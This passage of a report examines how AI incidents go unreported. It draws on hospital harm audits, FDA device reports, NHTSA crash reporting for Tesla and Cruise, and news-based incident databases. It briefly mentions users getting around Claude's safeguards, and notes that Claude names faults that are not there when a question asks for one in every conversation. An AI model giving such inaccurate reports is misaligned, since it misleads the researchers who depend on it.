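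In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic concedes part of the criticism: a handful of companies hold most of the data, and their analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot that began in February 2026, before the Observatory article appeared, Anthropic let three outside research groups choose the questions. The groups were from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Claude answered each group's questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and the groups received totals and summaries but not the conversations themselves.

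Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the limits of this access. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company, but Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy and decided which results to share. It redacted or removed groups of results covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations, depending on the study. The studies again left out business customers.

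Accounts of the removals differ. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study of 249,834 Claude conversations that apparently came out of the pilot, describes the missing conversations (fewer than 5%) as violating Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of results about misuse and redacted only those that described how users got around its safeguards.

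Filtering conversations out of the logs has little effect on estimates of common AI uses. If a company removes 4% of conversations and 10% of the rest are about coding, coding's true share of all conversations is between 9.6% and 13.6%. But a type of misuse that made up 3% of all conversations could disappear from the logs completely, so filtered logs are much less reliable for studying harm than for studying everyday use.

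In the pilot, each outside group first tried its questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, so it could check Claude's answers against the original text. This check is useful because Claude can report problems that are not there. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even where it behaved properly.

Outsiders still cannot check how Anthropic drew its sample or what it removed. Researchers could test a company's figures by recruiting a few thousand users who agree to export their own chat histories, as the Delft donors did. The company would run its analysis on the same accounts, and researchers would compare the results with the exported text. This would reveal conversations that the company had dropped or misclassified, at least among people willing to take part. A similar audit could test whether companies report the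 AI incidents in their logs.

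## What audits of hospital, drug and medical-device reports found

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported, but auditors have measured this for patient harm in hospitals. Hospitals ask staff to report harm, and doctors and nurses also keep a chart on every patient, whether or not anyone files a report. An auditor can look for harm in the charts and check whether the hospital has a report of it.

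*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on medical systems for adverse event reporting, in which people report harm that a treatment or product may have caused. It describes a similar system for AI as a critical first step toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation.

### Finding harm in patients' charts

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programs. It drew a random sample of 780 people on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses searched their charts with a version of the Global Trigger Tool, a checklist of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. A billing code for a condition that the patient did not have on arrival, or a return to hospital within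 30 days, also counted as a clue.

These clues pointed to 420 cases. Physicians read those patients' charts and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The harm was serious in 128 events, such as those that prolonged the hospital stay or led to death. In the other 174, it was temporary but needed treatment.

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG investigators described each event to the hospital where it had happened and asked whether any of the hospital's incident reporting systems had a record of it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had records of 40, or 14%. If the events were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 18%.

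The true reporting rate could be higher, because hospitals were searching for reports that were about two years old and may have lost some or been reluctant to hand them over. It could also be lower, because the physicians could find only harm that had left a trace in the chart, and staff probably report other harm even less often. Estimating how much harm appears in neither the charts nor the reports would require comparing overlapping lists.

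Hospitals did no better with the most serious events, recording only 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The missed events included a fatal case of septic shock and four fatal bleeds after treatment with blood thinners. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while an infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness.

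Hospital staff probably remembered the deaths but had not thought of them as incidents. In surveys of crime victims, by contrast, the concern was that people would forget minor events.

### Did staff fail to recognize the events, or keep quiet?

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each missed event. The percentages below are shares of all 293 events and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

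| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| **Staff did not see the event as reportable** | **62%** |
| No visible error | 12% |
| Expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| Little harm, or staff had put it right | 11% |
| Not on the hospital's list of reportable events | 9% |
| Common in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| Patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
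| No reason given | 2% |
| **Staff usually report such events but did not this time** | **25%** |

On this account, staff had not recognized about 72% of the missed events (62/86) as reportable. If they had reported everything they usually report, the hospitals would have recorded 38% of events instead of 14%.

The 25% may include events that staff recognized and deliberately withheld, but administrators suspected more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or a belief that a colleague would file the report. The administrators were guessing at other people's motives long afterwards, and a hospital may find it easier to say that staff did not realize something was reportable than that they hid it. The split between the two groups is therefore less reliable than the overall 14%.

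Reports to outside authorities are a better test, because the hospital's own records show what it knew. In the 2008 sample, about 12% of events met a state's rules for mandatory reporting, but hospitals reported only 1%, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*. Most of the reportable events were also missing from the hospitals' internal systems, so the main problem was that hospitals failed to identify them.

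HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* later examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. State or Medicare rules required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and they reported 5. They may have misunderstood the rules for the other ten. With only 15 reportable events in the sample, the true share that hospitals report could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

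The chance that an event reaches a regulator is the chance that the hospital records it multiplied by the chance that the hospital passes it on. In that later sample, hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of 266 events. If they record reportable events as often as others, the result is

(94/266) × (5/15) ≈ 12%

Recording every reportable event would raise the share that reaches the regulator to 33%, and passing on every recorded event would raise it to 35%. Fixing only one of these problems would still leave the regulator unaware of about two thirds of reportable events.

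### The repeat audit

The 94 events come from a second national audit, which covered 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Physicians had found 299 harm events, and in 2023 hospitals supplied information on 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had not captured 49% of those 266 events, and investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of the events, compared with 14% ten years earlier.

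In a companion memo, HHS OIG takes the higher rate as a sign of improvement. But the second audit counted "other surveillance systems" as well as incident reports. The first audit had also accepted some other records, such as infection logs, so the two measures overlap. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. A hospital that searches its own charts will find harm that nobody reported, so the higher rate does not show that staff had become more willing to report.

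The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff regarded 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*). Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. About a sixth did not meet the hospital's criteria, which at several hospitals covered only serious injury or death. Hospitals accepted that they should have captured 8% (Danford, 2025, *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals*).

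A hospital that defines harm narrowly can miss most harm even if it fully follows its own rules. In 2012, HHS OIG recommended a common list of potentially reportable events. In 2025, it was still asking federal agencies to align their definitions, and its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists that recommendation as unimplemented. AI incidents also lack an agreed definition.

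### Voluntary reports and drug side effects

Other audits found even lower reporting rates. An earlier HHS OIG study found no incident report for 112 of 120 events, according to the trade-press article *OIG state of the union hospitals still underreporting adverse events*. In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients at three large American hospitals. The Global Trigger Tool found 354 adverse events, an automated screen of billing data found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

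Part of the difference between Classen's result and the 14% in the 2012 audit may come from what counted as a report. Of the 40 events in that audit that hospitals had recorded, 11 were in specialized systems such as infection logs. Without them, the rate would have been 10%. Classen's three hospitals are also too few to represent the whole country.

Drug regulators face a similar problem because they rely on doctors and others to report suspected side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared these reports with a more thorough search for side effects. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The studies used very different methods, so the median does not describe any particular country or drug.

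| Audit | What reports were compared with | Share of events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients, 2008 | 293 events from charts | 14% |
| Medicare patients, 2018 | 266 events from charts | 35% to 51%, including other surveillance |
| Earlier HHS OIG study | 120 events | 7% |
| Classen and colleagues | 393 events from all three methods | 1% |
| Hazell and Shakir | 37 studies of drug side effects | 6% (median) |

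Most of the evidence on medical devices is weaker because it comes from surveys of health workers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled such surveys. About 45% of health professionals said they had come across harm or a problem involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The share of events reported can't be calculated as 17/45, or 38%, because these percentages count people rather than events. If, out of 100 professionals, 45 had each seen ten events and 17 had each reported one, they would have reported 17 of 450 events, or about 4%.

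### AI devices in the FDA's database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. As of December 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,357 devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical images.

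A legal duty to report does not guarantee complete reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study of device makers' reports in general. The researchers found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate or late information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

The studies of AI devices did not compare MAUDE with patients' charts, so they cannot give a rate of missed events. Recalls offer a rough check, because a recall shows that somebody found a problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports in MAUDE for only 52 of 903 AI devices. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 29 of those 43 had no report in MAUDE. When the researchers added safety notices from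 18 European countries, 22 of the 43 still had neither a report nor a notice.

Users did not necessarily fail to report harm from those 22 devices, because a manufacturer may find a fault and recall a device before it hurts anyone. The researchers also matched records by company and device name, which could miss reports that used another name. Still, the result shows that an empty MAUDE record is poor evidence that a device has no problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that more devices in an older group of AI devices had a recall (5.8%) than had an adverse event report (5.2%).

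Existing reports come mostly from very few products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but this conflicts with its own breakdown, where the top four product categories account for 82%.

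A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate rates from its counts. A glucose monitor that thousands of people use every day will produce more reports than an equally reliable scanner in a few hospitals.

Some reports also describe harm that the device did not cause. MAUDE contained two deaths linked to AI devices, both involving the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not to blame. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan missed a patient's disease, but after investigating, it attributed the error to a human analyst. Counting MAUDE reports can therefore overstate one kind of harm while missing another.

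### How often can anyone tell whether AI was involved?

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) describes a review of 429 reports about AI devices. The reviewers judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). For another 148 (35%), the reports did not contain enough information to tell. The true share of events to which AI contributed could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 60%, depending on how many of these 256 events involved a contribution from AI.

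*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted in Tuoi Tre News, found a similar problem in more recent data. It counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. Only about 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. An algorithm could still have contributed to some of the others, because a surgeon who gets a wrong reading may not know which part of the device produced it.

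One of the devices helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years afterwards. The increase is a reason to investigate, but without the number of operations it does not show that AI made the device more dangerous. The company that owns the device says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

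Manufacturers and users may also disagree about what happened, and an outsider with only the database cannot tell who is right. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed an event in only one of them. It attributed some of the others to the way data appeared on screen, but did not fully explain each case to Reuters.

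The FDA's forms do little to help. Recent reports in openFDA, the agency's public data service, used a code for insufficient information about the device problem 17,327 times and a code for a software problem 10,231 times. None of the most common codes refers to AI. In the data that Babic and colleagues analyzed, all reports on AI devices lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for other devices. Without a date, nobody can check whether a problem began after a software update.

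The codes in device reports may be wrong even when they are filled in. *MADE* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training software to label these reports, warns that nobody has extensively validated the existing labels and that some come from manufacturers with an interest in the outcome.

A vague report can still be a warning sign. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 9 of the 18 AI devices that had a report or notice with the code for insufficient information, compared with 21 of the 77 that had any report or notice. These numbers are small, but they give regulators a reason to follow up on vague reports.

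### How far the comparison with AI goes

The hospital and drug figures are reference points that cannot simply be applied to AI. If a regulator received ten reports of AI incidents, the actual number would be about 20 at a reporting rate of 51%, 71 at 14%, and 1,000 at 1%. The medical audits do not show which of these rates is closest to the rate for AI incidents. Even within the 2012 audit, the share reported ranged from 6% for catheter events to 100% for falls, so the overall rate depended heavily on the mix of events.

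AI failures may be harder to recognize than many medical injuries, such as falls, because a device that works as intended can still make wrong predictions. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, this does not prove a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A doctor could not detect this from one patient's result, so a report about one patient would not reveal it.

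There is also less independent evidence about how AI devices affect patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the 1,357 authorized devices.

AI systems can record their own behavior far more completely than a nurse can record a patient's care. Anthropic's scan for further break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, while the 2012 audit began with 780 patients. A developer could adapt the trigger tool to its logs by having software flag clues, such as a failed login on an outside system, for people to review.

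An AI developer would need to search many more records than a hospital, though. Physicians found 302 harm events among 780 patients because harm in hospitals is common. If one AI conversation in 10,000 involved an incident, a random sample would need three million conversations to contain 300 incidents. If triggers flagged 1% of those conversations and caught 80% of the incidents, people would have to read 30,000 conversations to find 240 incidents. The developer would also have to check some unflagged conversations to learn that the triggers had missed the other 60.

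The 2012 audit worked because patients' charts recorded both the care and its consequences. For many AI incidents, an auditor would have to link two records that belong to different organizations. A chatbot's log may contain dangerous medical advice but not what happened to the person who followed it, while that person's hospital chart may describe the injury without mentioning the chatbot.

Hospitals that use AI devices are a good place to try this because they already keep charts. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals and is looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). If those hospitals saved each device's output with the patient's chart, physicians reviewing a case of harm could check what information the staff had received from the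 AI.

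## Crash reports for automated driving in the United States

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make or operate cars with automated driving to report certain crashes. This is probably the longest-running mandatory reporting scheme designed for AI incidents. NHTSA has investigated late, missing and incomplete reports. It has found several reasons why companies miss crashes, but it has not published an estimate of how many they miss.

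### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies only to companies that the agency names. The list now has 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers of software and parts. The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver pays constant attention. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

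A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. Without the 30-second margin, a company would not have to report a crash in which the system handed back control a second before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) also mentions drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are in control. The margin brings in some crashes that the system did not cause, for example when a driver switched it off 25 seconds earlier.

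The deadline runs from the company's "notice" of the crash, which may come long after the crash itself. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company need not have verified it. The delay between a crash and its report therefore has two parts:

total delay = time until the company has notice + time until it files

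The order limits only the time between a company learning of a crash and reporting it, so a company that first hears of a crash a year after it happened and files within five days has met its deadline.

NHTSA has amended the reporting deadlines several times. In May 2023, it introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

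| | 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, but not for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with some minor crashes exempt |
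| Nothing to report that month | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

The longer deadline for the most serious crashes probably has few drawbacks for NHTSA. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's follow-up often began several days after a report, and that most companies contacted it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. Companies had also complained that the one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely.

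Two other changes make omissions harder to detect. One, in 2025, ended the requirement that a company with no new crashes or updates confirm this every month. The requirement meant that someone at the company had to check. It also let NHTSA distinguish a company with no crashes from one that had ignored the order, which NHTSA can no longer do from the filings because neither company submits anything.

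NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, unless they have different information about it. It had found that duplicates added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion. But comparing companies' reports of the same crashes can show which ones a company missed. For example, if a robotaxi operator reported 50 crashes and its software supplier, which had the same duty, reported only 40 of them, the supplier missed ten.

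Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the new exemptions and said the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

In May 2026, after considering fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. It rejected proposals for independent verification because verification would delay reports and add to companies' work. The agency said it already checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. It has not published the results of those checks as a rate. The order expires in April 2028, three years after the latest amendment, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

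The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, so it depends on other sources for information about dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. One of its investigations concerns traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a Level 2 system. According to Electrek (2026), NHTSA had documented 80 violations by December 2025, 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from media reports.

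### Crashes that Tesla's telemetry misses

When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla was unaware of some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a hood that lifts to protect pedestrians. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry, but it did not say how many.

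The agency added that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. That figure describes American crashes in general in 2021, not the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla reports. Tesla can also learn of a crash from a customer, a lawyer or the news, and most crashes without an airbag deployment are not reportable for a Level 2 system.

The next table shows how far apart the two percentages could be, assuming that airbags deployed in 18% of 1,000 police-reported crashes involving a Level 2 system. All the other numbers are invented.

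| | Crashes | Reportable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 180 | 180 | 170 |
| No airbag, but someone went to hospital or a pedestrian was struck | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Other | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 210 |

Here the company reports 70% of the crashes it should. Most of the unreported crashes are in the second row, where telemetry is least likely to help and the victims may be outside the car. Telemetry can also miss reportable airbag crashes, because a crash is reportable if an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved, and a Tesla may not detect that the other car's airbag has deployed.

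NHTSA's review of 510 crashes that Tesla reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023 provides more evidence about reports that perhaps should not count. Investigators set aside 50 (10%) because the crash was unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged, and they could not classify another 65 (13%). Some of the 50 may still have been reportable under the 30-second rule. Investigators also relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions because they had video and data logs for only some of the crashes.

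Getting reports early is worth some false alarms, because NHTSA can remove those after an investigation but can't investigate crashes it doesn't know about.

### Reports that arrived months late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, many of them submitted in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it told the agency it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

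In October, the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 110 reports and asked when the company first received notice of each crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) raises two possible technical causes. If a faulty part in the car never sent the data, Tesla may not have had notice. If the data arrived but Tesla's software failed to flag the crash, the company arguably did have notice, because the order's definition includes electronic information from vehicles. Anthropic was in a similar position when it overlooked the January break-in recorded in its own transcripts.

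Late reports can also indicate that a company is looking for its own reporting mistakes. NHTSA understood that Tesla had found some data sources were not identifying crashes as intended and had begun searching older data. A company that never searched its old records would file fewer late reports and might appear more punctual.

According to the letter, Tesla stated in some reports that it had learned of the crash from an employee's verbal notification, a data privacy request or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. This suggests that routine detection had missed these crashes, although the letter does not give the number from each source.

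NHTSA separately asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. *The Independent* had covered Tesla's claim that a drunk driver was responsible. The order's criteria do not include fault, and an allegation that the system was engaged can be enough to require a report. The agency therefore also asked what Tesla does when its telemetry does not support an allegation in a complaint or lawsuit. The letter does not establish that this crash was reportable.

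The public may never see most of Tesla's answers, because the company asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) to keep the marked parts of its response secret permanently. Tesla argued that they would show competitors how it identifies and investigates incidents. In January 2026, it complained about having to answer several investigations at once, including the one into late reports. NHTSA does not appear to have published the audit's outcome, so the total number of late or missing reports is unknown.

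Another investigation, into how FSD performs when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the car's cameras, found another possible cause of missed crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with the system engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period it was studying. This is weaker evidence than a count of missing crashes, but it points to a problem that better telemetry alone would not solve, because a company may receive the data and still not recognize that the crash involved its system.

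One of the nine incidents in that investigation was a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported 212 days later, on June 27, 2024. NHTSA does not say when Tesla had notice of the crash, so it is unclear whether the report was late under the order. The day after the report, Tesla began developing an update to the relevant part of the system, but NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the update.

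Missing a few reports can matter a great deal when investigators are looking for a pattern. Suppose that a fault has caused four similar crashes and that NHTSA would investigate after three reports. If each crash independently has a 90% chance of being reported, the chance of at least three reports is

4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 95%

At a reporting rate of 50%, the chance falls to 31%. The agency would probably have to wait for more crashes before it noticed the fault.

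### What Cruise left out of its report

Robotaxi companies are less likely than carmakers to overlook a crash, because they run their own fleets and their cars usually have more sensors and better data connections. But they can still leave important facts out of a report.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but omitted the dragging, which many of its employees already knew about.

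California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. That November, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. A law firm hired by Cruise had earlier blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

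A check for missing reports would not have revealed the problem, because Cruise had reported the crash and the serious injury. The report omitted the part of the crash that most clearly involved a decision by the AI, since a human driver had caused the first impact and the robotaxi had little time to avoid the second. An audit of incident reports therefore needs to compare their contents with video or logs, as well as check for missing reports.

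Outsiders can do only part of this with NHTSA's published data. Companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The agency also removes the exact day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number, which makes it harder to match a report to a news story. In the July 2026 data, Lambert (*Tesla's record month*, 2026) found four fatal crashes that the public had never connected to Autopilot or FSD.

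### Why a company with more reports may not have more crashes

Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver assistance systems that July, its highest monthly total. NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports a year on Level 2 systems from some 43 companies, or 309 a month. Tesla's July total was about three quarters of that monthly figure.

As with medical devices, these counts cannot show whose product is more dangerous without a measure of use, and companies do not have to report mileage. Tesla is also more likely than other manufacturers to hear about a crash, because most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned in the Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers to file claims afterwards.

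Such a company has to learn two things before it can report a crash: that the crash happened and that the system may have been engaged. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a crash may go unreported if the customer does not mention the system and the car did not record its use. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = reportable crashes × share the company hears about × share of those it connects to the system

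The following example compares two invented companies whose customers drive the same number of miles with the system engaged.

| | Company with telemetry | Company relying on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share it hears about | 90% | 50% |
| Share of those it connects to the system | 100% | 30% |
| Reports | 90 | 30 |

The second company has twice as many crashes but files a third as many reports. Dividing by mileage would not correct this, since both companies have the same mileage. A regulator that treated the number of reports as a safety score would also discourage companies from installing better telemetry.

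Comparing one company's reports over time has a similar weakness. If Tesla has fixed its data collection, its reports could rise without any increase in crashes. Greater use of FSD could also have contributed to the July record. The 2025 amendment complicates longer comparisons, because a Level 2 crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed away.

NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and is not designed for comparing companies. In the Autopilot investigation, the agency put more weight on how the crashes happened than on how many there were. For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them (54%), it was visible for at least five seconds. Missing reports could make that percentage too high or too low, but they would not change what investigators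 found in those 59 crashes. Such evidence is enough to identify a defect, even without a crash rate.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

In comparisons between automated cars and human drivers, the crash figures for human drivers are usually less complete. Robotaxi companies must report many minor collisions to NHTSA, while figures for human drivers often come from police reports. In its study of the cost of crashes in 2019, NHTSA estimated that drivers do not report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

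To estimate the true number of human crashes, researchers can divide the police count by the share that reaches the police. For property damage, this means multiplying by 2.5 (1/0.40), and for injuries by about 1.5 (1/0.68). Suppose that the police record two property-damage crashes per million miles of human driving, and that a robotaxi company reports three per million miles. The comparison depends on how many human crashes go unreported:

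| Human crashes not reported to police | Corrected human rate per million miles | Robotaxi rate compared with human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 50% higher |
| 33% | 3.0 | About the same |
| 50% | 4.0 | 25% lower |
| 60% | 5.0 | 40% lower |
| 70% | 6.7 | 55% lower |

Robotaxis appear more dangerous than human drivers when no correction is made, but considerably safer when NHTSA's estimate of 60% is used. Researchers also need to count the same kinds of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Since June 2025, for example, robotaxi companies have not had to report a crash in which another car hit their vehicle and caused less than $1,000 of damage, provided that nothing more serious happened. Leaving such crashes in the human figures would make robotaxis look safer than they are.

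Tesla's published crash rates require a different adjustment. According to NHTSA, Tesla typically expresses them as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment, which leaves out most minor crashes. If airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes, there are about 5.6 police-reported crashes (1/0.18) for every one with an airbag deployment. Comparing the airbag crashes of a car of average safety with all police-reported crashes could therefore make the car appear more than five times as safe as average. Seat-belt tensioners also count as pyrotechnic devices, so the factor for Tesla's measure would be somewhat smaller.

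Comparing automated and human-driven vehicles only on crashes in which an airbag deployed would avoid much of the underreporting problem, since drivers are less likely to fail to report these crashes to the police. But these crashes are rarer, so a small fleet needs many more miles to produce a reliable rate.

The corrections for minor crashes are uncertain. NHTSA based its estimates partly on a telephone survey that asked people about their recent crashes, including those they had not reported to the police. Respondents may have made the same forgetting and telescoping errors as in surveys about household repairs and crimes. If they were more likely to forget crashes they had not reported, the true share of unreported crashes is higher than NHTSA's estimate.

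## Incident databases built from news reports

There is little official public reporting of harm involving AI outside a few fields such as driving and medicine, so researchers who want to count AI incidents of every kind rely mostly on databases compiled from news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

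Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and modeled it on aviation's accident archive, according to his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The database covers incidents in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to publish. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 about two years later in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). The numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026, though the highest number is not a count of entries.

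According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions, and most of them sent in articles they had come across. The database therefore depends heavily on what these people read.

The OECD monitor is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) or unrelated. By September 2026 OECD listed about 17,000 entries. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 5,312 of the 14,530 entries then listed were hazards rather than incidents.

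### Six filters between an incident and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the table are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an incident could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A teenager slowly comes to depend on a chatbot |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI was involved | A rejected loan applicant doesn't know that software scored the application |
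| Recording | A record exists and survives | The user deletes the conversation |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company's lawyers keep it confidential |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only story is in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The story describes a general trend, not an event |

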